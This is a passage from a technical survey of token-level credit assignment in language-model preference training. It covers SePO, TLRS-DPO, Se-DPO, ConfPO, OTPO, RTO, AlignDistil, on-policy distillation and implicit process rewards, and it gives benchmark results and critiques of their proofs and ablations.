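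Their own sweep of selection rates gives little evidence that training on the discarded tokens does harm. For Llama 2 Chat 7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.4% when they kept 10% of the tokens to 14.8% at 50%, then stayed near 14.7% as they kept more. A minority of the tokens therefore seems to be enough for training.

SePO looked more useful when the data were poor. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13B policy on an older, lower-quality dataset, DPO and SimPO made it worse, but SePO raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 13.6%. SePO did less well on mathematics and coding, where it beat all the baselines in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning the policy is supposed to learn.

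### Penalizing "risky" tokens in rejected responses

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, leave DPO's loss intact and add a penalty. They compute the policy's current log ratio for each token of the rejected response and turn it into a non-negative risk score $r_t$. A token counts as high-risk if

$$r_t \ge m + \kappa \cdot \mathrm{median}_t\,|r_t - m|, \qquad m = \mathrm{median}_t\, r_t.$$

The penalty is the average risk of these tokens, and its strength grows during training. Ji and Wan sometimes describe this as down-weighting risky tokens, but the penalty pushes those tokens' probabilities down harder than DPO alone would.

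The function that produces the risk scores affects how selective the threshold is. Ji and Wan allow ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a rejected response has log ratios of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Its risk scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so both medians are zero and every token passes the threshold. The penalty pushes equally hard on the tokens at 0.1 and 0.4. This case should be common because DPO tends to make most tokens in rejected responses less likely. Softplus, the other function they suggest, is a smooth version of ReLU that avoids the problem.

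Ji and Wan report that their method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 58.7% with DPO to 70.6%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 58.3% to 67.5%. They also reimplemented earlier methods, including TIS-DPO, which raised the share of safe responses from 76.2% to 82.9% in their tests. That is a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 22.3 in the original TIS-DPO experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF. The two experiments used different base models, but TIS-DPO's advantage may be much smaller outside its original setting.

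SePO treats a token with a high log ratio in a rejected response as a good part of a bad answer and does not train on it, while TLRS-DPO treats it as a mistake that the policy is learning to make. SePO's results favour caution about training on rejected tokens. For the smallest Llama policy, training on more of them lowered the win rate at four of five selection rates for preferred tokens. The two interpretations could both be right in their own settings, because SePO takes its log ratios from a finished model and TLRS-DPO takes them from the policy in training. But neither paper checks the selected tokens against human judgements.

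### Credit that changes during training

*Se-DPO* recomputes the weights at every step. It assumes that each implicit reward is a noisy measurement of the token's true reward. To minimize noise in the margin for a given amount of signal, a token's weight should be proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the noise variance. If two tokens have equally large true rewards, the one with twice the noise variance would get half the weight.

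Neither the true reward nor the noise can be observed, so Se-DPO uses the size of the current implicit reward in place of the true reward, and the reference model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, as a guide to the noise. A tiny neural network, trained alongside the policy, combines the two into a weight for each token. The weights in each response average 1. Because the network receives the size of the implicit reward but not its sign, a token in the preferred response with a strongly negative reward can get as much weight as one with a strongly positive reward.

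The results for Llama 3 8B, with training pairs ranked by ArmoRM, are mixed:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score | Average length, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 | 1,837 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 | 1,882 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 | 2,215 |

Se-DPO's answers are 21% longer than DPO's, but it still leads after adjusting for length. Its fall on MT-Bench is harder to dismiss. In the run with PairRM rankings, the overall score fell from 8.0 to 7.4. Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing and humanities in that run, but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics.

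The argument for updating the weights is that token importance drifts, as described earlier. The early and final top fifths of tokens by learned credit overlapped by only 33.6%. In the same run, the early and final rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.493. For the size of the raw implicit rewards, tracked in a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model, the overlap was 56%. Early importance therefore predicts the overall order moderately well, but it is a poor guide to which tokens will end up with the most credit.

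This drift is a good reason not to fix the weights early, but it is a weaker objection to TIS-DPO, SePO and TGDPO, which take their scores from fully trained models. The static version tested in *Se-DPO* computed its weights after about 4% of training, when the policy had barely moved from the reference model. This version scored 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as DPO. Freezing weights from the end of a full run would have been a fairer test of whether they need to keep changing.

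### Weights from confidence, similarity and position

Other methods select tokens without estimating token rewards. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) keep only the tokens whose probability under the current policy is at or below the average for the response. This selects about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end, and needs no extra model. They justify the rule by showing that unlikely tokens have larger gradients. But this follows largely from how a softmax works, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits goes to zero as its probability approaches 1. The same would be true of any text, even text without preference labels, so it doesn't show that unlikely tokens decide preferences.

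Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, introduce OTPO, which gives more weight to tokens that resemble tokens in the other response. This rests on the assumption that the parts two answers have in common are more likely to address the question. OTPO matches tokens using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total distance. The distance $M_{ij}$ is measured between the model's internal representations of preferred token $i$ and rejected token $j$. The algorithm chooses a table of matches $\Gamma$ that keeps $\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij}$ low, with extra terms that spread the matches out and keep each token's total close to 1. A token's weight is its total in this table. OTPO then rescales the weights so that they sum to the length of the shorter response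 in each of the two responses.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) uses a simpler criterion, position. It multiplies the contribution of the token at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that weights decline along the response. The stated reason is that preference training already changes early tokens more than later ones, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from them. This inference is weak, because training may change early tokens more even if they are not the ones that matter.

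The decay could also help by reducing the influence of length. With $\gamma = 0.995$, doubling a response from 200 tokens to 400 raises its total weight by only 37%. Liu and colleagues found that TIS-DPO's weights tend to rise with position in long responses. When they applied the same decay to correct for this, the share of safe answers rose from 96.7% to 97.9%.

### Do the gains depend on choosing the right tokens?

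A weighting scheme can help without finding the tokens that decided the preference. It may balance the lengths of the two responses, hold the policy closer to the reference model or act like a better value of $\beta$. Shuffling the weights within each response would separate these explanations. The total weight and its spread would stay the same, and only the placement would change. None of these papers reports that test, but some include related controls. The figures give the control's shortfall in percentage points, measured by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 except for TIS-DPO, where they refer to the share of safe answers:

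| Method | Random choice or weights | Equal weights or all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | 4.3 to 5.6 | 1.3 to 1.8 (SimPO) |
| OTPO | Not tested | 0.8 (same total weight) |
| TIS-DPO | 76 | 22 |
| SePO | Not tested | 0.8 to 2.5 (SimPO) |
| Se-DPO | Not tested | 9.2 (DPO) |
| TLRS-DPO | Not tested | 11.9 (DPO) |

ConfPO has the cleanest comparison with random token selection. On Mistral 7B, selecting the same share of tokens at random gave a length-controlled win rate of 23.3%, compared with 27.1% for SimPO on all tokens and 28.9% for ConfPO. The order was the same on Llama 3 8B. Training only on the more confident tokens did not improve on the starting model, so ConfPO's gain does not come just from training on fewer tokens. But its advantage over SimPO is close to the standard deviation of about 1.6 points. On Llama 3 8B, the raw win rate rose by 7 points while the average response grew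 by half, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.3 points.

Yoon and colleagues found larger gains, of 5.2 points for Mistral and 4.0 for Llama 3, when they applied the rule to DPO. This version sums the selected log ratios without dividing by their number, so dropping half the tokens also shrinks the margin, much as a lower $\beta$ would. Zhu and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ alone gave DPO a large gain. Without a random control or a matched $\beta$, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the choice of tokens.

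Length explains most of OTPO's gain. On Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 48.1% for DPO and 53.4% for OTPO. When Li and colleagues kept OTPO's total weight for each response but spread it evenly over the tokens, the win rate was 52.6%, which is about 85% of the improvement. Even weighting also shortened the answers by almost exactly as much as OTPO did.

Li and colleagues also tested SamPO, which balances the totals by dropping random tokens from the longer response. It beat DPO by 4 points in the same setting, where DPO had made answers 14% longer. In three other settings, where DPO had changed the length by less than 4%, SamPO did slightly worse than DPO, and OTPO's gains shrank to 0.5 to 1.7 points.

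TIS-DPO's two controls are weaker evidence for its estimated weights than they first appear. With all weights equal to 1, the share of safe answers fell from 96.7% to 74.9%, about the same as for DPO. With random weights, it fell to 21%. But Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5, and a negative weight reverses the update, making a preferred token less likely or a rejected token more likely. The equal-weight control is fairer, but the estimated weights also change the balance between the two responses, since they can reach 4.5 in a preferred response and only 1.6 in a rejected one. Liu and colleagues also do not report answer lengths.

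Ji and Wan come closest to a controlled test by removing token-level scoring from TLRS-DPO. Accuracy on a subset of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 80.7% to 75.1%. DPO scored 72.4%, so about a third of the gain over DPO remained without token-level scoring. The evidence for SePO is indirect. When Yang and colleagues trained the small scoring model on too little data, the larger policy ended up worse than before training. This shows that poor token selection can do harm, but not that good selection finds the deciding tokens.

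The methods also differ in which tokens they favour. OTPO favours what the two responses share, ConfPO favours tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, and Se-DPO favours tokens where the policy has moved furthest from the reference model, in either direction. Given "It is 56" and "It is 54", OTPO would match the shared words exactly and so favour them, although the label depends entirely on the number. All three methods reportedly score better than their baselines, so a better score is poor evidence that a method has assigned credit correctly.

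Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on credit assignment. They asked GPT-4 which words made a response harmless, then checked where those words ranked among TIS-DPO's weights. The average percentile was 69 for the version with opposite prompts, 78 for separate fine-tuning and 88 for DPO run twice. Random weights would give about 50. The three versions rank in the same order on safety. But the target words were harmless-sounding ones such as "unethical", so a score that favoured safety vocabulary would also do well.

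## What is gained by giving the log ratios to PPO as dense rewards?

The log ratios seem to help mainly by giving PPO a reward that is easier to learn from. They contain no information about preferences beyond what the DPO model has already learned, but they spread the reward over the whole response instead of leaving it all to the last token. The main evidence comes from Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which *DPO Meets PPO* introduced. RTO uses log ratios to score new responses that the policy generates during training, whereas the token-weighting methods train on a fixed set of preference pairs.

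### How RTO works

RTO first trains a DPO model, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, on preference pairs. This model then stays fixed, while a second policy $\pi$ starts from the reference model. In each round, $\pi$ writes responses to a batch of prompts, and PPO updates it using this reward for each token:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} \beta_3\, r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

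The coefficient $\beta_1$ sets the weight of the DPO model's token credits, and $\beta_2$ sets the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. In the last term, a separate reward model scores the whole response, and $\beta_3$ weights that score. RTO uses this score to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. Only the ratios between the coefficients matter, so $\beta_3$ can be fixed at 1. The main experiments used $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and $\beta_2 = 0.01$.

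In the earlier example, DPO doubled the probability of "56" from 0.40 to 0.80. If the new policy currently gives that token a probability of 0.60, RTO adds $0.05 \times 0.693 = 0.035$ to the token's reward for the log ratio and subtracts $0.01 \times 0.405 = 0.004$ as a penalty. The token's reward is then 0.031 before the reward model's score.

RTO never updates the DPO model during PPO, unlike some methods that learn log ratios from final-answer labels.

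### Benchmark results

The experiments started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and used preference pairs and prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 prompts with ranked responses. Arena-Hard's style-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for certain answer styles, much as AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
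|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | 20.13 | 11.97 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. SimPO came within 1.5 points of RTO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 without reinforcement learning, but scored well below RTO on Arena-Hard.

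RTO also matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 performance with about an eighth of the data, and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off. This comparison overstates RTO's data efficiency if its DPO model had already learned from all the preference pairs.

The two runs differed in more than reward density. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and started its value network from that model. RTO used a 1-billion-parameter model for both purposes, alongside the 8-billion-parameter DPO model. The learning rates also differed.

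### The sample-complexity argument

*DPO Meets PPO* also gives a theoretical reason to expect token rewards to help. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, every response has $H$ tokens, and a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under an ideal policy. A learner searches for the most probable response by proposing responses one at a time and observing their rewards. If it observes only each response's total reward, in the worst case it has to try all $A^H$ responses.

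If the learner observes a reward for each token, it can add them up to get the probability of every prefix it has visited. Adding tokens to a prefix never makes it more probable, so if the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, the learner can rule out every response that starts with a less probable prefix. By Proposition 3.2, $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ attempts are then enough. With $A = 10$ possible tokens, $H = 20$ positions and $\xi = 2$, that would be 1,000 attempts instead of $10^{20}$.

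The proof undercounts the prefixes that the learner must rule out. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and $\xi = 1$, so that the best response has a probability of at least one half and the stated bound is 4 attempts. In a 20-token response, the learner can choose a wrong token at any position, and the rest of that attempt gives no information about what follows the correct token. The learner may therefore need about 20 attempts. Counting the prefixes at each position separately gives a bound of $H A^{\xi+1}$, or 20,000 attempts in the previous example. This is still far fewer than the learner would need if it observed only the total reward for each response.

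A more serious limitation is the assumption that the learner observes true token rewards. RTO has to estimate them from comparisons between whole responses, which do not determine how the reward divides among tokens. The assumption also makes the learning problem much easier, because these token rewards are the ideal policy's log-probabilities. A learner that could look them up for any token could simply generate text with that policy.

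Theorem 4.2 covers a learner that has only comparisons. Assuming that each token's reward is a linear function of known features, it bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound adds up the uncertainty about each token the best policy would write. However, shaping does not change the comparisons, so collecting more of them may not shrink the bound unless the chosen features rule shaping out.

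### What PPO would converge to

Without the reward model's score, RTO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This has the same form as the objective behind DPO, so the same solution applies:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}.$$

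If the two coefficients are equal, the optimum is the DPO model itself. Even though PPO trains on fresh responses, it would then use a lot of computation to recover a model that RTO had at the start.

If $k$ is greater than 1, the optimum extrapolates beyond the DPO model in the direction that DPO moved the reference model. If DPO has found the exact optimum for some reward at a given $\beta$, RTO's optimum is the best policy for the same reward at $\beta/k$. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, DPO raised the better one to 73%, and $k = 5$ would raise it to 99.3%. RTO's main settings also give $k = 5$, and its DPO model used $\beta = 0.1$, so without the reward model RTO's optimum would be the policy that ideal DPO training would reach at $\beta = 0.02$. This is only a rough guide, because the PPO code also normalises rewards. Retraining DPO with a lower $\beta$ would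 target the same policy with much less compute.

Extrapolation also creates an incentive to write more. With $k = 1$, the soft value of the log-ratio reward is zero at every prefix. For other values of $k$ it is

$$V_k(s) = \beta_2 \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\text{dpo}}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(c \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s)}\right)^{k-1}\right],$$

where $c$ is the rest of the response. When $k$ is greater than 1, this value is positive wherever the two models still disagree about the continuation, and a policy that ends its response gives it up. When $k$ is less than 1, the value is negative, which favours stopping early. This may be part of the reason why RTO needs another reward to keep responses to a reasonable length.

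With that reward included, the optimum gains a factor of $e^{\beta_3 r(x,y)/\beta_2}$, so the policy can also learn preferences that the reward model captured and DPO missed. RTO might therefore beat DPO because of extrapolation, because of the extra reward, or because dense rewards help PPO get closer to the optimum. Fresh samples matter for all three, since PPO needs text from the policy as it changes, but these samples have no new labels. The DPO model may also score them inaccurately, because its reward tends to track length on such text.

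### Paying the same total at the last token

RTO's ablations isolate the effect of dense rewards with a run called DDPO, which gives the policy the same total reward as RTO but assigns all of it to the end marker. Semi-RTO gives each sentence's total reward at the end of that sentence. RS-PPO gives the log ratios token by token, then subtracts their total from the last token's reward, so the rewards sum to the reward model's score alone.

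| Run | Placement of the log ratios | Total reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Every token | Log ratios plus reward model | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | End of each sentence | Log ratios plus reward model | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | Last token | Log ratios plus reward model | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | Every token, then subtracted at the end | Reward model only | 27.52 | 19.2 |

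The first three runs have the same optimal policy, so the differences between them come from how well PPO optimised the reward. Moving the reward to the last token lowered the score by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 7.2 on Arena-Hard, where DDPO did no better than DPO.

The way PPO estimates advantages helps to explain why log ratios are useful as dense rewards. At each token, PPO computes a temporal-difference error, which is the token's reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. It then sums these errors from that token onward, multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each later token. An error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.006. In a long response, a reward at the end therefore affects the early tokens almost entirely through the critic, which first has to learn which prefixes lead to that reward. Log ratios give the early tokens a nearby reward even while the critic's predictions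 are still poor.

RS-PPO uses potential-based shaping, with the prefix sum as the potential until the response is complete. It has the same optimal policy as PPO with the small reward model alone, yet it scored about as well as RTO, so RTO's results did not depend on extrapolation or on the DPO model's total score for a response. RS-PPO also beat the PPO baseline by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, even though the baseline used a much larger reward model. The published comparisons do not include PPO with the small reward model and no log ratios, so they do not show how much of that gap came from shaping.

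A smaller experiment on Reddit summaries showed the same pattern without a reward model, using Pythia 2.8B and coefficients of 0.1 and 0.05. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to DPO's in 61% of 100 comparisons and to the last-token version's in 67%. The last-token version tied with DPO. After one epoch, the average DPO reward was about 0.4 for RTO and −0.2 for the last-token version. A DPO model's average reward on its own responses can't be negative, because it equals $\beta$ times a KL divergence. So the last-token version still scored lower on this reward than the DPO model that supplied it.

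These results support dense rewards, but they don't show that the log ratios credit the right tokens. Testing that would require spreading the same total reward evenly or at random over the response, and none of the ablations does so.

### AlignDistil: training on the whole distribution

PPO learns only from the tokens that the policy happens to sample. The DPO and reference models, however, give a log ratio for every token in the vocabulary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, use all of them by turning the RTO objective without its reward model into distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. At each prefix, the teacher's logits combine those of the two models:

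$$z^* = k\, z_{\text{dpo}} + (1-k)\, z_{\text{ref}}.$$

The policy then minimises its KL divergence from the teacher at every prefix of a response. Training needs no critic, and the policy's updates do not depend on which next token it sampled.

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues states that this distillation is equivalent to the RLHF objective with the DPO reward. That is exactly true only when $k = 1$. Writing $q(\cdot \mid s)$ for the teacher's next-token probabilities, the full objective is

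$$\beta_2\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\log Z(s_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right], \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{dpo}}(a \mid s)^k\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{1-k}.$$

The proof drops $\log Z(s_t)$ as a constant. The term is the same for every next token, but it varies with the prefix, which depends on the policy's earlier choices. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) gives the same derivation for one fixed prefix, where dropping the term is valid.

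In the earlier two-token example, the opening A makes a correct answer more likely than the opening B does. With $k = 2$, the full objective's optimal policy opens with A 72.8% of the time, while the distilled policy does so 75.7% of the time. The two differ because AlignDistil's version of the objective leaves out how a token affects later rewards.

The full method changes the teacher in two ways. It replaces the reference model in the reward with a reverse DPO model, trained on swapped labels as in TIS-DPO, and it extrapolates further where the two DPO models disagree more:

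$$z^*_t = z_{\text{dpo}} + \alpha_t\,(z_{\text{dpo}} - z_{\text{reverse}}), \qquad \alpha_t = c\,\mathrm{TV}_t + 0.001.$$

$\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, which ranges from 0 when they agree to 1 when they have no tokens in common. The constant $c$ was between 10 and 20 in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two models of 1.5 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard:

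| Method | Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 6.4, 3.6 | 14.4, 14.8 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 10.7, 6.8 | 14.1, 15.5 |
| PPO | 4.9, 3.0 | 18.1, 13.7 |
| RTO, earlier version | 8.9, 5.9 | 16.5, 16.6 |
| AlignDistil, preferred responses from the dataset | 11.8, 6.0 | 21.2, 21.8 |
| AlignDistil, fresh responses | 12.9, 6.7 | 19.5, 23.0 |

AlignDistil clearly led on Qwen2.5. On Qwen2, DPO with a lower $\beta$ matched AlignDistil on Arena-Hard and beat RTO on both benchmarks. The RTO baseline predates the revision that Zhang and colleagues credit with fixing RTO's overlong responses, so the comparison doesn't test RTO in its current form. Sampling fresh responses from the current policy made little consistent difference to AlignDistil, which suggests that such sampling is not the main source of its gains.

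Raising the fixed extrapolation weight from 1 to 2 on Qwen2.5 increased the length-controlled win rate from 18.4% to 25.2%, but nearly doubled the average response length from 2,332 to 4,434 tokens. The adaptive weight reached a win rate of 21.2% with an average of 2,424 tokens. AlignDistil's loss ignores later rewards, so the incentive described above can't explain the longer responses. Extrapolation may instead exaggerate DPO's existing tendency to produce longer answers.

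Zhang and colleagues also compared learning speeds on 10,000 prompts, using the same reward and penalty for each method. Optimising a single reward for the whole response was slowest. Token rewards were faster, and distillation was more than twice as fast as token rewards. As in RTO's ablations, the form of the reward made a large difference even though its source stayed the same.

### On-policy distillation as a log-ratio reward

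The connection between distillation and log-ratio rewards is not specific to DPO. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher $\pi_T$ at each prefix. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability of an arbitrary reference model to show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

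Minimising the left side is therefore equivalent to maximising a log-ratio reward with a KL penalty of equal weight. This is the $k = 1$ case, in which the best student copies the teacher and the choice of reference model has no effect. If its coefficients were equal, ordinary RTO without its reward model would also be distillation from the DPO model.

Yang and colleagues then raised the weight on the reward to try to surpass the teacher. They trained a version of Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning on mathematics and distilled this teacher back into the original model. On four competition benchmarks, the teacher averaged 46.0%, ordinary distillation 46.5%, and extrapolation with a weight of 1.25 reached 48.0%. Training the teacher for another 100 steps raised its average only to 46.9%, so a short training run doesn't fully explain the gain from extrapolation. On coding, the teacher averaged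 61.2%, ordinary distillation 60.8% and extrapolation 62.1%.

A weight of 1.5 could make training unstable and reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student exploits tokens whose log ratios are biased upward. Responses also grew longer as the weight increased.

When the weight differs from 1, the choice of reference model matters. A teacher larger than the student is compared by default with the student's starting model, but that ratio mixes the effect of the teacher's training with differences in size and knowledge. Yang and colleagues got better results by comparing the teacher with its own earlier version, though this requires running another large model.

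Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use this kind of ratio to improve a student that is already stronger than the teacher. Their method, Direct-OPD, compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and uses the log ratio as a reward for a different model, with a penalty for leaving that model's own starting point $\pi_S$. For a penalty weight of $\alpha$, the optimum is

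$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T,\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The student copies the change in the teacher rather than the teacher itself. *D^2-OPD* (2026) points out that the student's optimum need not lie on the line through the teacher and its reference model, whereas the extrapolated policies of Yang and colleagues all do.

A 7-billion-parameter student first scored 56.7% on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, above its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's 51.3%. Ordinary distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. With the same teacher, Direct-OPD raised Qwen3 1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% and Qwen3 4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 processors. Reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 A100s for the small model and about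 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. With the same number of reinforcement learning steps, training the small model and transferring the change also made the larger model more accurate than training it directly.

This works only while the log ratio remains informative on the student's text. Feng and colleagues found that a higher average log-ratio reward could go with lower accuracy. Training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the teacher's direction than training on 2,000, but lowered its AIME accuracy from 48.8% to 45.6%. They suggest that late in a long response, the student's text becomes too unfamiliar to the small models for their ratio to be reliable. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) also cautions that the log ratio recovers the teacher's original reward only if the teacher reached the exact optimum, which a finite training run may not do.

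## How can labels on final answers yield rewards for intermediate steps?

An implicit process reward model learns to score every step of a solution from labels that mark only whether the final answer is correct. Training fits the whole response's log ratio to the label, and the reward for a step is the change in the prefix sum over that step. These scores help select good solutions and speed up reinforcement learning. But in the most informative ablation, the extra benefit came from the score of the whole response, not from how it was divided among the steps.

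### Fitting the log ratio to outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, keep DPO's implicit reward but replace preference pairs with outcome labels. Let $r_\theta(y)$ be $\beta$ times the log ratio of the response, and let the label $l$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\, l \log \sigma(r_\theta(y)) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big)\Big].$$

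Other losses also work, including DPO's own loss applied to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Cross-entropy needs no pairs, so it can use a problem for which every sampled solution was wrong.

Writing $q_t$ for the prefix sum after $t$ tokens, Proposition 3.1 of Yuan and colleagues states that

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, s_{t+1}\right].$$

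The right side has the form of the soft value derived earlier for a reward that arrives at the end. The proof starts from $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$, which is the trained model's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. If the reference model generates the rest of the response, the ratio for the remaining tokens averages 1, because the trained model's probabilities sum to 1. The average of the whole ratio is therefore the ratio for the tokens already written.

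This argument assumes only that both models are language models and that the reference model gives nonzero probability to anything the trained model can write. Unlike DPO's derivation, it doesn't require an optimal policy. The proposition therefore holds even for untrained models and can't show that the step scores are accurate. The reward inside the average is the model's own score $r_\theta$, not the true outcome. The prefix sum measures progress towards a correct answer only if $r_\theta$ is accurate for all the ways the solution might continue, including those that never appeared in training.

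### What an ideal model would give each step

Cross-entropy scores each response separately, so the prompt's constant, which cancels in DPO, remains. Suppose the training solutions come from the reference model, which solves the problem with probability $p(x)$. The loss falls as correct solutions score higher and wrong ones lower, but the average of $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's solutions must stay at 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives wrong solutions no probability and gives each correct one $1/p(x)$ times its probability under the reference model.

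In other words, the ideal model is the reference model conditioned on getting the answer right. If $p(s)$ is the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from prefix $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{p(s_{t+1})}{p(x)}.$$

A step's reward is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the step changes the chance of success.

Take the problem "A shirt costs $40. The price falls by 25% and then rises by 10%. What is the new price?" Suppose the reference model answers correctly half the time. The table follows a solution that contains a slip and then corrects it, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues use:

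| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Step reward | Prefix sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 40 is 10, which leaves 30. | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 10% of 40 is 4, which makes 34. | 0.1 | −0.104 | −0.080 |
| No, the rise applies to 30, so it is 3. | 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| The new price is 33. | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

The slip gets a clear penalty, and the correction gets the most credit because success had become unlikely. The total is $\beta \log 2$, or about 0.035, as it would be for any correct solution to this problem. The scores can rank solutions but can't be used as probabilities, because even an ideal model would give a correct answer a predicted probability of only $\sigma(0.035)$, or about 51%.

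### Choosing among candidate solutions

Yuan and colleagues tested these scores with best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. They took about 33,000 math problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and checked the final answers. They also trained the reward models starting from that Llama model. For the test, three different models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and each solution's score was its lowest step reward. The solution in the table above would score −0.104 and would probably rank below one without a mistake.

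The main baselines were two explicit process reward models, which Yuan and colleagues retrained on the same problems and solutions. Math-Shepherd labels a step by sampling continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra samples. Collecting its data and training it took about 39 times as much computation as doing the same for the implicit model trained with cross-entropy. AutoPSV, the other baseline, labels steps with a separately trained verifier.

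The table gives the accuracy with 64 candidates, followed by the average over all three models and all three values of N. KTO is another preference loss that works without pairs:

| Selection method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
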